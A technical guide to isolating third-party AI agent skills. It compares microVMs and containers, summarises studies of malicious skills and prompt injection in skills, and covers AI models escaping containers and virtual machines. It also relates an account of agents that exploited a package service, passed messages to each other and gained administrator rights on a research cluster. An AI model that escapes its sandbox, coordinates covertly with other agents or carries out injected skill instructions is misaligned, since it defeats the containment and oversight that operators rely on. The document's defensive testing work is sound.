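A sandbox policy normally applies to everything inside the sandbox. If invoice-reader shares a microVM with a skill that publishes a newsletter, invoice-reader can use that skill's network access too. A permission manifest lists what a single skill may do, much as an Android app declares that it uses the camera.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) finds that none of OpenClaw, Anthropic's skills and MCP has a formal model that restricts an extension to what it declares. Its tool, SkillFortify, checks skills against their declarations before installation. SkillFortify's scores on a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills imply that it caught about 93% of the malicious ones, with no false alarms. SkillFortify's analysis of how data flows through a skill found nothing that simple pattern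 matching had missed.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) enforces manifests while a skill runs. Each manifest entry sets a permission, such as reading files or posting to the web, to "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". An entry can also restrict the permission, for example to a particular folder. SkillGuard checks each tool call against the manifest using hooks, which are commands that an agent program runs at fixed points.

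Shell commands are harder to check, because one command can start a script that does many things. SkillGuard has a second AI agent read the command and any scripts it refers to and list the permissions they need. In one example, an attacker had added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents, and its script uploaded the document to the attacker. The manifest did not include permission to post to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

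The researchers tested SkillGuard on 50 tampered skills in each of two forms, one where the harmful instruction blended in with the task and one where it was obvious. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded without and with SkillGuard.

| Agent program and model | Blended instruction | Obvious instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% |
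| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% |

With SkillGuard, the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 87.1% to 80.6%. The whole drop came from Codex CLI, probably because some manifests lacked permissions that its way of working required. SkillGuard also increased token use by 24.7% on average. Codex CLI took almost twice as long to run, while Claude Code finished sooner because it tended to stop when SkillGuard refused a request.

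These models were small and already old by late 2026, so the exact rates may not carry over. The test also automatically approved every permission in a manifest, whereas a real user might have refused some.

A larger problem is that someone who writes a malicious skill can also write its manifest, and would declare every permission the attack needs. The test instead matches a case where an attacker tampers with a trusted skill, because two researchers wrote each manifest from the clean version of the skill. An operator should therefore treat a manifest from a stranger as a request and compare it with the skill's stated purpose.

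Manifests also miss attacks that use permissions the skill legitimately has. One tampered email skill forwarded every message in the inbox to an outside address, using the same permissions it needed to send ordinary email. Another used only its permission to read and write files to change politically sensitive words in a document. Pan and colleagues conclude that network permissions should name specific domains or addresses.

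Adding a manifest to a microVM can separate skills that share the sandbox and cover tools that run outside it, such as email. The microVM enforces its limits without relying on a model to understand a script. If SkillGuard's second agent overlooked an upload hidden in invoice-reader's PDF library, the egress policy could still block it.

### Airlock

Docker Sandboxes and Tracekit Box keep the proxy, the keys and the logs on the host. An agent that escaped to the host could switch off the proxy, take the keys and edit the logs. Airlock (November 2026), by Abdollahi and colleagues, moves all three into a second virtual machine.

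Its strict threat model treats both the host and the guest as possible attackers, and assumes the user writes a sound policy. A malicious host can still delay either machine, but it should not be able to read or alter what the machines exchange.

Processor features in Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture protect both the agent's VM and a second VM. The agent's VM has one device for connections and one for files. The second VM serves both devices through memory that only the two VMs can access. It checks each request against the policy and replaces fake credentials with real ones.

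It also copies its log to an append-only service on other machines, so entries already stored on that service would survive if an attacker later took over the second VM. A new encrypted web connection does not open until its log entry is stored.

The researchers measured the cost with OpenClaw and GPT-6.1 Sol on 12 tasks, running each task six times. In the baseline, OpenShell and the agent ran in the same protected VM.

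| Average per task | Baseline | Airlock | Airlock with outside log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 85.7 s | 91.4 s (+7%) | 95.0 s (4% more than Airlock alone) |
| Local processing | 15.5 s | 20.7 s (+33%) | Not reported |

The total rose by only 7% because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. In separate tests of the connection between the two machines, throughput was 51–70% lower for large transfers, although very short messages took slightly less time than in the baseline. Most file operations lost at most 14% of their throughput, but small writes that had to reach the disk before the program continued lost 35%.

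The differences between tasks are less reliable. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock because the agent happened to take fewer steps.

No commercial processor with Arm's features was available, so the team used a development board that imitates them in software. The timings are therefore estimates, and the board cannot show how well the real hardware would resist an attack.

An operator can still use part of the design by running the network proxy in a second, ordinary microVM. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the proxy would then be in another virtual machine instead of on the laptop, though this setup does not protect against a malicious host. Many of Tracekit Box's flaws were in its proxy, so the second microVM could be worth the extra memory for a company that runs skills for customers. For one person running invoice-reader, a well-tested proxy on the host is probably enough.

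### A policy for invoice-reader

The policy below assumes that the agent program runs on the laptop and the script runs in a microVM. It uses plain language rather than any product's format, and its sizes and times are starting points.

```
INSTALL (no invoices in the sandbox)
  Files in:    the skill's folder, read-only
  Network:     pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, HTTPS only
  Save:        an image with fixed versions of the libraries

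RUN (new microVM from the saved image)
  Files in:    copies of the PDFs, read-only
  File out:    totals.xlsx, at most 5 MB
  Network:     rates.example.com, HTTPS, fetch requests only
  Names:       host looks them up and refuses internal addresses
  Secrets:     placeholder for the rates key, for that host only
  Output:      at most 200 lines to the model
  Limits:      1 GB memory, 2 GB disk, 5 minutes
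  Afterwards:  delete the microVM

AGENT PROGRAM
  Shell:       every command goes to the microVM
  File tools:  the invoices and the skill's folder, read-only
  Turned off:  email, MCP servers, SSH agent forwarding,
               shared skills store, commands embedded in SKILL.md
```

Neither step has access to both the package registry and the invoices. A malicious library can still run during the second step, but it can contact only the exchange-rate service. The operator has to start `uv run` in offline mode in that step so that it uses the saved libraries and doesn't look for new ones.

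The operator should choose the exchange-rate service instead of accepting the address in the script. If a malicious skill author runs the service at that address, the script could send it invoice totals disguised as rate requests, even if every other address is blocked. A central bank's public rates would be a better source, and the skill might then need no key. Better still, the operator could download the month's rates in advance and copy them in with the PDFs. This requires a small change to the script, but the second step could then run without network access.

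Once the spreadsheet leaves the sandbox, the user should open it with external links disabled and, as the threat model requires, compare a few totals with the PDFs.

Docker Sandboxes can come close to this policy. The user would put copies of the PDFs in an empty folder, share only that folder, trim the list of allowed addresses, and turn off the skills store and SSH forwarding. Docker runs the whole agent in the VM, so the policy also has to allow the model provider's address, and the proxy supplies the key. The invoices could also be leaked through that address.

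In Tracekit Box, the operator can tie the rates key to one host, but the list of allowed hosts has no setting for the type of request. The first version also accepts only public images, so the operator would have to publish the saved image or put the libraries in the workspace.

If the script fails on a scanned invoice and the model tries to install a text-recognition program, the policy will block the download. The user should add the program to the install step, where there are no invoices to steal, and rebuild the image. Opening the package registry during the run would be quicker, but it would give the script another way to send the invoices out.

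## Assessing how hard the boundary is to break

The policy for invoice-reader controls what crosses the microVM's boundary, but does not help if the script can break out through a flaw in the VMM or the host kernel. Nobody can rule out such a flaw, so an operator has to rely on indirect evidence: how much host code the script can reach, how many flaws researchers have found in that code, how quickly fixes arrive, and what happened when capable attackers tried to escape.

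### Five products on one server

Andronchik and Lokhmakov gathered the first three kinds of evidence for five sandbox products. They ran the products with default settings on one physical server and measured six properties. They did not attempt any escapes. They chose not to replay old exploits because each exploit tests only one flaw, and most would fail in some of the sandboxes simply because of how those sandboxes are built.

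| | e2b | arrakis | microsandbox | gVisor | daytona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | Firecracker | Cloud Hypervisor | libkrun | gVisor | runc |
| Distinct host system calls, light / heavy work | 13 / 13 | 5 / 8 | 22 / 25 | 33 / 41 | 57 / 62 |
| System calls the filter allows | 55 | Unknown | No filter | 84 | No filter |
| Host details leaked, out of 28 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Hardening layers on by default, out of 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
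| Layers that need a change to the product's code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Engine flaws published in 24 months (escapes) | 2 (2) | 2 (1) | 0 | 3 (0) | 4 (4) |
| Age of the engine version in use | 399 days if self-hosted | 471 days | 1–3 months between updates | Current | Current |
| Public fuzzing of the engine | None | Test code that nobody runs routinely | None | Continuous | Two small tests |

The last column describes Daytona better than containers in general, because Daytona starts every sandbox in Docker's privileged mode. This mode turns off Docker's usual system-call filter and several other protections that an ordinary Docker container keeps.

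### System calls and filters

The researchers counted system calls by attaching a tracing tool to the host process behind each sandbox. They ran a trivial command and a Python script that loads two data-analysis libraries, each 100 times. The heavier Python workload barely changed the number of distinct calls for the microVMs, because the guest's kernel handles most of Python's system calls.

These counts come from ordinary work, and a hostile program could cause more. The filter sets the upper limit, and Firecracker's allowed 55 system calls, more than twice the 24 in its 2020 design. The low count for arrakis may also understate its use of the host kernel. Cloud Hypervisor can pass disk operations to the kernel through a shared queue, so a single system call may cover many operations.

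Cloud Hypervisor has a filter on the 32 threads that run the guest and its devices but not on the main one, so checking only the main thread would give the wrong answer. On Linux, an operator can check every thread of a running VMM with one command, using the VMM's process number:

```
grep Seccomp: /proc/<pid>/task/*/status
```

A value of 2 means that the thread has a filter, and 0 means that it has none.

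In a container, a filter limits the script directly. In a microVM, it matters only after an attacker has taken over the VMM.

Firecracker has the tightest system-call filter of the five, yet both of its recent flaws could help an attacker reach the host. One flaw is in Firecracker's own PCI code and the other is in the jailer, the program that confines Firecracker, so the filter's short list of allowed system calls is little guide to either. Andronchik and Lokhmakov wrongly conclude that the flaws lay in the part of the kernel that the filter still allows Firecracker to use.

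### Which kernel answered the probe

The researchers also listed 14 kernel features and files that past exploits have used, and tested whether a program inside each sandbox could reach them. On this measure, two microVMs did no better than the container.

| Product | Reached, out of 14 | Kernel that answered |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 5 | gVisor's Sentry |
| e2b | 7 | The guest's Linux |
| microsandbox | 11 | The guest's Linux |
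| daytona | 11 | The host's Linux |
| arrakis | 12 | The guest's Linux |

The last column shows why the numbers are not comparable. Suppose invoice-reader exploits one of these features in daytona. The host kernel handles the request, so a successful exploit gives the attacker control of the host. In microsandbox, the same exploit gives the attacker control of the guest's kernel. The attacker still has to break libkrun or KVM (the host kernel's virtualisation code) to get any further.

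Andronchik and Lokhmakov come close to this point when they note that success depends on the version of the guest's kernel, but they don't account for it in their ranking or in their explanation of e2b's good score. They credit Firecracker's filter, which restricts the Firecracker process on the host and doesn't apply to system calls made inside the guest. The score is more likely due to the way e2b built its guest kernel and the limited rights it gives programs in the guest.

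A test of device files has the same problem. All three microVMs recognised nine of ten standard device commands, while gVisor and daytona recognised three. The researchers infer that a hostile guest can reach the host's drivers, but the guest's own drivers would normally answer those commands. A request reaches the host only if a guest driver passes it to a virtual device.

One of the 14 probes revealed something about the host. An arrakis guest can open `/dev/kvm`, the file programs use to start virtual machines. Three harmless queries confirmed that it worked, so a guest can probably start virtual machines of its own. This feature, nested virtualisation, makes the host's KVM code do extra work for the guest, and that code became important a few weeks after the study.

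The ranking is therefore not a reason to avoid microVMs. To compare them with containers, an operator needs a list of what the guest can reach on the host: the virtual devices, any shared folders and KVM.

### Host details visible inside the sandbox

For the leak test, the researchers read 28 pieces of system information inside each sandbox and compared them with the host's. They took all 140 readings within half a second, so the host's values had little time to change.

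e2b and microsandbox leaked nothing. arrakis revealed the processor model because of a default setting that the operator can change. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and the product name stored in its firmware, because the Sentry does not yet supply its own version of either. Most of daytona's ten leaks follow from sharing the host's kernel. They include the kernel version, the revision of the processor's internal software and the serial numbers of two disks.

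These details help an attacker, although none of them lets a script escape the sandbox. An attacker who knows the kernel version can tell which exploits might work. The publisher of invoice-reader could use a disk's serial number to recognise the same machine every time, even if the user deleted the sandbox after each run.

The count for daytona depends partly on chance. In an earlier run on the same server, it leaked nine details because leftover disk connections made the host's list of disks differ from the sandbox's. A sandbox that scored zero could also still leak identifying details. None of the 28 readings covers domain names in network settings and certificates, which helped the OpenClaw agent that AISI tested identify its operator.

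### Hardening layers

A host can use further Linux protections to confine the process behind a sandbox. The researchers looked for seven, including a system-call filter, reduced administrator rights and a limit on the number of processes. They could not assess SELinux, one of the seven, because the server used a rival system.

gVisor had four layers by default and microsandbox had none, but this does not make gVisor four layers safer. gVisor depends on these protections for its isolation, while a microVM adds them on top of a virtual machine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore compare products by how many layers an operator could add only by changing the product's source code. All three microVMs score zero on this, and daytona scores five, four of them because of privileged mode.

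Even that comparison is based on reading source code. The researchers did not add the layers and check whether the sandboxes still worked. They suspect that one layer, which maps the VMM's administrator account to an ordinary user on the host, would stop some microVMs from using KVM.

The default setup for e2b deserves more attention than its score suggests, because it ran Firecracker with full administrator rights on the host. Firecracker's jailer is partly meant to remove those rights, so e2b apparently does not use it in the usual way. An attacker who took over the VMM would still be limited to the 55 system calls the filter allows, but could make them as the host's administrator.

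### Published flaws, and why zero says little

The researchers searched six public sources for flaws published in the 24 months to 20 May 2026 and found 11 across the five engines. All four runc flaws could let a container escape. The three gVisor flaws either exposed information or affected only the inside of the sandbox.

The "escapes" in the table include possible ones. Firecracker's PCI flaw and one flaw in Cloud Hypervisor might each let a guest take control of the host, but nobody had published a complete attack. The other Firecracker flaw, in the jailer, let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov call the two Firecracker flaws the project's first published flaws of the escape type, although their own history of the project includes a possible escape from before 2021.

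With so few flaws per engine, a difference of one or two means very little. A high count can also result from people searching harder. libkrun's count of zero is the hardest to interpret, because it could mean that libkrun has no flaws, that nobody has looked hard, or that its developers fixed flaws without publishing them.

The first explanation is unlikely for about 72,000 lines of code. libkrun also attracts much less attention than its rivals. It has about 2,100 GitHub stars, against 34,200 for Firecracker, and the researchers found no public fuzzing or academic study of its security. They leave it out of the ranking because putting it first would have rewarded it for being little studied.

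Serious errors can go unnoticed for years, even in heavily used code. *Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the Januscape flaw, which let a guest attack the host through KVM, had existed for about 16 years before developers fixed it in June 2026. Any count of published flaws would have missed it until then.

Januscape also exposes a gap in the study's method. Because KVM is part of the Linux kernel, the study counts its flaws among the roughly 3,500 kernel flaws published in the same period, not against any microVM engine. The researchers assume that a host-kernel flaw leads to an escape from a microVM only if the VMM also has a flaw. But a guest can trigger Januscape by its own actions alone, as its discoverer, Hyunwoo Kim, explains in Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026). All three microVM products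 depend on KVM, so counts of two flaws or none understate their exposure.

Kim warns in particular about hosts that run untrusted guests and offer nested virtualisation. Because arrakis offers nested virtualisation by default, that update is urgent for operators who run it on an old host kernel.

Kata Containers, which the study did not cover, had two published escapes in the summer of 2026. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) both describe flaws in how Kata shares host folders with the guest. The second flaw, rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, lets an administrator in the guest become administrator of the host. Firecracker has no shared folders, so it avoids this kind of flaw.

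### When the product holds back the engine's fixes

Cloud Hypervisor disclosed its two flaws on 20 February and 14 May 2026 and released a fix for each the same day. Neither fix reached arrakis users, because arrakis specifies Cloud Hypervisor version 44.0. Its developers chose that version in February 2025 and had not changed it after 12 newer releases. When the study ended, the first fix had been available for 90 days. An operator who judged arrakis by Cloud Hypervisor's record would have thought it fully up to date.

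The same-day fixes are weak evidence that developers fix flaws quickly. Developers who learn of a flaw privately usually publish it once the fix is ready, so the delay between publication and fix is zero however long the fix took. The longest delay the researchers found for any engine was 26 days, for a flaw in runc.

gVisor works in the opposite order. Its developers fixed four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before publishing them. Operators who installed every release were safe long before anyone announced a problem. Operators who installed only updates labelled as security fixes had no reason to install these.

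For e2b, the study gives a lag of 399 days, counted from 17 April 2025. That date is doubtful because e2b uses Firecracker 1.14.1, which probably came out later. A more reliable figure is 44 days, the time since Firecracker 1.14.4 fixed the flaw in the PCI code. An operator also needs to know whether e2b turns PCI on. These figures apply to self-hosted e2b. Customers of e2b's cloud service cannot see which version it runs.

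daytona was up to date, because its standard installation uses the copy of runc that comes with Docker. The researchers had first reported the opposite. They had assumed that users install runc from Ubuntu, which declined to fix three of the flaws in that package because the changes were too intrusive. So the same product can be current or vulnerable depending on the installation command, and the version number that counts is the one on the running host.

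### Fuzzing

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also looked for fuzzing of the five engines that anyone can inspect.

Only gVisor has a fuzzer that runs continuously and posts its results publicly. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzz targets, but its automatic checks only confirm that they compile. One target covers the virtual disk, where a member of the Qubes OS security team found the serious flaw of May 2026 by hand. runc has two fuzz targets, which run on an outside service.

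Firecracker's repository has no fuzzer, but it does have a setting that makes Firecracker easier to test with an external one. libkrun's repository has neither. Amazon probably fuzzes Firecracker internally, though, as the researchers acknowledge.

The researchers also found no sign that fuzzers had discovered any of the five recent flaws in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor. gVisor's fuzzer may still be useful, because a flaw that it catches early may never receive a public record. The published flaws are therefore largely those that it missed.

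### Why there is no overall score

Averaging these measures would hide important differences. daytona receives fixes promptly, but it leaks ten host details, such as a disk's serial number, which prompt fixes don't conceal. arrakis has a filter on the threads that handle its devices, but its VMM has known flaws. gVisor has the best public testing, but a microVM keeps the script further from the host's system calls.

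A score would also need a number for libkrun's missing record. Counting it as zero flaws would make microsandbox look best, and any penalty would be a guess. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also argue that operators care about different things. The owner of invoice-reader might ignore a leak of the processor model but reject any VMM with an unfixed escape. A company that hides its infrastructure from customers would care about both.

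An old VMM with a published escape is a good reason to reject a product, or to update the VMM by hand, whatever the product's other results. The study dates from May 2026, so anyone using it should check the current versions first.

### Escape trials and side channels

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., March 2026) tested whether AI models could escape from 18 containers with known weaknesses. The best model escaped in about half of its attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which was tested later, escaped from almost all of the containers.

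Every container in that benchmark had a known flaw or a bad setting, so the result does not show that models can escape from a well-configured, updated one. The benchmark did not test virtual machine escapes. For operators who use containers, the result means that a model is now likely to find and exploit a known weakness, and that checking settings matters as much as installing updates.

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary QEMU virtual machine, even after the tester had updated the VM. When the model attacked Firecracker, it locked up the host but did not escape.

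The security company's post counts three escapes from QEMU, although the first attempt only locked up the host. The agent program ran outside the virtual machine, so the model could identify exactly which software the host used. A third-party skill would usually have less information about the host. The Firecracker result comes from a single test, and the tester thinks the model might have succeeded with more time. The result is encouraging evidence for a small VMM, but it does not guarantee that the boundary will hold.

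Trail of Bits concludes that the host needs a Linux distribution that delivers fixes quickly, because fixes for some of the flaws existed but had not reached the tester's older version of Debian. It also concludes that an operator should choose a VMM built with few features, since even a virtual display gives an attacker more code to attack.

In 2023, Weissman and colleagues tested Spectre-type side-channel attacks against Firecracker 1.0.0 and 1.4.0. These attacks exploit the way processors execute instructions before knowing whether they are needed. Removing virtual devices does little to stop them, because the information leaks through the shared processor. Protection depends on updates to the processor and the host kernel, and a company with many customers can also keep those customers on separate machines.

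### Does sandboxing suffice?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) uses the events behind the Hugging Face break-in as his main example. OpenAI's agents could reach the outside only through a service that supplied software packages. They found flaws in that service, and agents then used it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI staff saw a message in late May 2026 but did not act until July, when the traffic crashed the service. Staff rebuilt the server without fixing a known flaw in its kernel, and two weeks later agents had administrator rights on a research cluster.

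Green is also concerned that agents can influence each other without breaking out of their sandboxes. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what other agents did. He argues that if the agents shared email or documents instead of a cache, the result would have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by itself between machines.

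Docker's shared skills store creates the same kind of opening, and a stronger VMM would not close it. Invoice-reader's install step should therefore download its packages into a fresh image, without a writable cache shared with other skills.

Others doubt that hardening can keep up. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra says focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months. A comment reproduced by LWN, a Linux news site, argues that, to an agent, defence in depth through sandboxes, kernels and hypervisors is the same problem several times over.

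Cotra's warning is about AI companies testing their strongest models, where the agents had an incentive to escape. Someone who runs invoice-reader with a public model usually faces a less capable opponent. But skill authors can use public models to write exploits, and those models are improving too.

The main reply is that AI also helps defenders find flaws. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, argues that defenders have the advantage because they can show a model all of their own code, while some attackers have to work in secret with weaker models. An attack on a modern system also usually needs several flaws in a row, so fixing any one of them can stop it.

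That argument is sound about finding flaws but weaker about what happens afterwards. A defender's discovery protects invoice-reader only once someone has written the fix, the VMM's developers have released it, the product has adopted it and the operator has installed it. arrakis failed at the third step, adopting the fix. An attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it without anyone else's cooperation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Two Sandbox Escapes, One Coalition, and 622 Patches* reports that a panel likewise identified slow patching and weak human oversight as possible weak links, more than the models themselves.

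The two sides disagree about whether defenders will find flaws faster than attackers, but their arguments lead to much the same advice. If defenders are faster, operators benefit only if they update quickly. If attackers stay ahead, quick updates still prevent the easiest attacks, and removing devices leaves less code in which to find flaws. The pessimistic view adds a reason to plan for an escape by keeping valuable keys off the host and storing logs on another machine, as Airlock does.

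### Updates and devices for invoice-reader

The policy for invoice-reader pins the versions of its Python libraries, which protects it from a malicious new release. Pinning the VMM and the host kernel, however, is dangerous. The operator should update both as soon as fixes appear, and rebuild the saved image on a schedule, perhaps monthly, so that the guest's kernel and the libraries do not fall far behind. Taking every stable release of the VMM is safer than waiting for one labelled as a security fix.

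Most of the features that caused trouble in 2026 are ones that invoice-reader can do without.

| Feature | Does invoice-reader need it? | What removing it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual disk | Yes | Cannot be removed, though Cloud Hypervisor's worst flaw was in this code |
| Command channel (vsock) | Yes | Cannot be removed, though Firecracker had an early flaw here |
| Network card | Only if it fetches rates during the run | The device's code, and a way to send invoices out |
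| Shared host folder | No, because the operator copies the PDFs in | The code behind both Kata Containers escapes |
| PCI | No | The code behind one of Firecracker's 2026 flaws |
| Nested virtualisation | No | The condition that Kim describes for Januscape |
| Display | No | Drawing code that a script has no use for |

Nested virtualisation is easy to overlook, because it is a setting of the host's kernel. On a host with an Intel processor, this command prints Y or 1 if it is on:

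```
cat /sys/module/kvm_intel/parameters/nested
```

On an AMD processor, the folder is called `kvm_amd`. The operator can turn the setting off unless something else on the host needs to run one virtual machine inside another.

The policy's five-minute limit also helps a little. GPT-5.6-Cyber worked for hours in the Trail of Bits test, so an agent that has to search for a new flaw from inside the sandbox would probably run out of time, but a skill that arrives with a finished exploit needs only a few seconds.

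## Testing the sandbox with malicious and ordinary skills

An up-to-date VMM does not protect against operator mistakes such as sharing the wrong folder or leaving a gap in the egress policy. To find such mistakes, the operator can run malicious skills in the finished sandbox and check what they manage to do. The test also needs ordinary skills, because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass a test made up only of attacks.

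### Choosing the skills

The tester can start with the attacks in the threat model. For invoice-reader, the tester could write one malicious variant for each of the eight threats, such as one that uploads the PDFs, one that adds a line to CLAUDE.md, and one that fills the disk. Testers who write both the policy and the attacks will tend to think of attacks that the policy stops, so they should also include skills written by other people. Malicious skills are rare in most registries, but the test does not have to match that rate.

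Each malicious skill should be paired with an ordinary version that does the same job without the attack. Gao, Liu and He (2026) built 60 such pairs for *RuntimeTickets*, some by inserting a published attack into a published skill and keeping the original as the ordinary version. If the attack does no harm and the ordinary version finishes its job in the same sandbox, the sandbox probably stopped the attack rather than breaking the skill.

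Whether a test reveals malicious behavior also depends on what the user asks the skill to do. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a PowerPoint skill with the same kind of malicious "backup" step as the Word skill in the SkillGuard example. The step appears only in the instructions for editing an existing presentation, so a tester who asked for a new one would see nothing wrong.

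### Planting secrets and fixing the criteria

A fake secret is most useful if its leak shows which protection failed, so the tester can plant a different one in each place and change them all for every run.

| Where the tester plants it | What it means if it reaches an outside server |
|---|---|
| The host's home folder | The skill got past the boundary, or the agent program fetched the secret for it |
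| The shared project folder | The egress policy let shared data out |
| The sandbox's own home folder | The skill looked for keys and sent what it found, but the host's keys are safe |
| The credential broker | The broker gave away the real value |

The secret in the sandbox's own home folder is a decoy. Without it, a run with no sign of theft could mean either that the sandbox protected the host's keys or that the skill never looked for any.

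The tester should also decide before the first run what will count as harm, as an attempt and as a finished job. Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrap*, did this for 91 malicious and 50 ordinary tasks, so that nobody could later count an attack as successful merely because the run looked suspicious. For one variant of invoice-reader, the record might look like this:

```
SKILL      invoice-reader, variant 3: script uploads what it can read
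REQUEST    "List and total the March invoices."
HARM       a host, project or broker secret arrives at the test server,
           or a host file outside the project folder changes
ATTEMPT    the decoy arrives, or the script contacts any address
           other than rates.example.com
JOB DONE   totals.xlsx has 14 rows and the correct sum
INVALID    the model refuses, a library is missing, or the proxy fails
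```

The attack may encode a secret before sending it, so the tester should search the server's logs for common encodings of the secret as well as its plain text.

### Five set-ups

The tester runs every skill in five set-ups on the same machine.

| Set-up | Boundary | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Open |
| 2 | Container | Open |
| 3 | MicroVM | Open |
| 4 | Container | Egress policy |
| 5 | MicroVM | The same egress policy |

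The run without a sandbox shows whether the attack works at all. It needs a spare physical computer that holds no real data and that the tester can wipe.

For tests with "open" network access, the tester can send all traffic to a test server that answers for every address and offers copies of the packages the skills need. The skills should not reach the real internet, since they may attack other people. Zhuang and colleagues similarly redirected dangerous traffic to harmless stand-ins.

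Set-ups 4 and 5 apply the same policy to a container and a microVM, so any difference between their results comes from the boundary, apart from chance. If a tester instead compared an ordinary Docker container, which can normally reach the whole internet, with a microVM product that filters traffic by default, the filter could account for the entire reduction in leaked secrets. Comparing set-ups 2 and 4 shows what the policy adds to a container, and comparing 3 and 5 shows what it adds to a microVM.

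This comparison works only if everything else is the same in both sandboxes, including the files, libraries, user rights, time limit and proxy. If the container shared the whole project folder while the microVM received only copies of the PDFs, differences in the results could come from file access rather than the type of sandbox. Kata Containers makes it easier to match the two setups because it can run the same container image inside a virtual machine.

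The model and the agent program must also stay the same. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, Claude Haiku carried out 27 of the 91 attacks in a minimal tool loop but 72 in Claude Code.

### Running the skills and recording what they do

Before each run, the tester should check that the sandbox is working as intended. In *Permission Denied*, a study of coding agents under strict security policies, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of check. They tried each forbidden action directly, tried ways around the restriction, such as starting a second shell, and confirmed that permitted actions still worked. If a required check failed, they discarded the sandbox and started a new one.

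The tester then has to record effects from outside the guest, because a skill that took control of the guest's kernel could falsify any log kept there. The test server's log, the proxy's log and the agent program's list of commands work equally well for containers and microVMs. Tracing system calls from the host would not give a fair comparison, because a microVM hides most of the skill's calls from the host. To detect file changes, Gao and colleagues compared file contents and permissions before and after each run.

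After each run, the tester deletes the sandbox and restores the host from a saved image. The tester also resets the agent's memory, installed skills, package cache and project folder, so that one skill's changes don't affect the next run. Prasakis took a similar precaution when comparing the features of microVM sandboxes, giving each product a fresh copy of the same test folder. Running the set-ups in random order also helps, in case the model provider changes something halfway through.

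### MalSkillBench

Testers who need many malicious skills can get them from *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a collection built to test scanners. It contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 ordinary ones. The ordinary ones come from the most downloaded skills on ClawHub.

The researchers generated 3,214 of the malicious skills. They started from real malicious Python packages and published prompt-injection texts, then used a language model to insert each attack into an ordinary skill. The model had been modified not to refuse requests, because a normal one would have declined most of the work. Another 703 skills came from public registries, and 27 from the test files of existing scanners.

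Each generated skill had to pass a test in a Docker container. A coding agent received a harmless request that matched the skill's description, while monitoring tools recorded system calls and file changes for up to six minutes. A program then searched the record for traces the skill was expected to leave, such as a connection to a particular address, and a second language model judged whether the intended behaviour had occurred. The skill passed if either check found that it had. If a skill failed, the generator could revise it up to three times.

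| How the attack works | Candidates that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | 1,346 | 94.5% |
| Instructions and code together | 568 | 91.9% |
| Malicious instructions | 1,300 | 75.8% |

The collection covers 15 kinds of behaviour, from data theft to changing the agent's goals. Combining these with the types of attack and the ways of hiding them gives 108 categories, each with at least one working example. Two researchers checked a sample of 300 generated skills and agreed with every label. They also reviewed the 703 skills from registries, which did not have to pass the container test.

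The best scanner caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the 4,000 ordinary ones. In the detailed results, it caught 97.6% of the malicious instructions, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that the strongest scanner "collapses" on them. Other scanners did worse on instruction attacks. Tencent's, for example, caught 74.8% of them, compared with 99.2% of the code attacks.

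Results also depended heavily on which skills the researchers counted. VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs, caught 21.6% of the whole collection but 87.9% of the skills from registries. Most of the registry skills used the same trick, a fake prerequisite that installs malware, and two accounts had published 81% of them. A sandbox test that used only the registry skills would be just as skewed toward that trick.

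### What the collection can show about isolation

MalSkillBench can show whether a sandbox keeps typical malicious skills from reading the host's keys and whether its egress policy stops uploads. It is a poor test of whether a microVM is harder to escape than a container, because only one of its 15 behaviours, gaining extra privileges, includes container escapes. That behaviour also covers simpler methods, such as misusing administrator commands, and Guo and colleagues do not report how many of the 277 skills generated for it try to escape. Most of the other behaviours target what the agent can already reach, so a container and a microVM with the same files and network access should give nearly the same result.

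The selection process makes the generated skills less varied than real attacks. An attack that stays inactive when it detects a container, or one that needs a Mac's password store, would probably have failed the test and been excluded.

MalSkillBench can also treat an attempted connection as proof of an attack, whereas a sandbox test must check whether the data arrived. For malicious instructions, the researchers accepted a skill even if the agent recognised the attack and refused, and their published counts do not separate these refusals from successful attacks. The tester should therefore run every skill without a sandbox first and keep only those that do harm.

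### Results that look like containment

**A missing program** can stop an attack before it tests the sandbox. Suppose a malicious skill reads invoices and then uploads them. If the egress policy blocks the download of the skill's PDF library, the script crashes before the upload, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the policy blocked the upload itself. Installing the libraries before the test prevents this mistake. For skills that need outside applications, *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) describes using stand-ins, such as a fake Gmail command, so that the skill runs long enough for the tester to see what it does.

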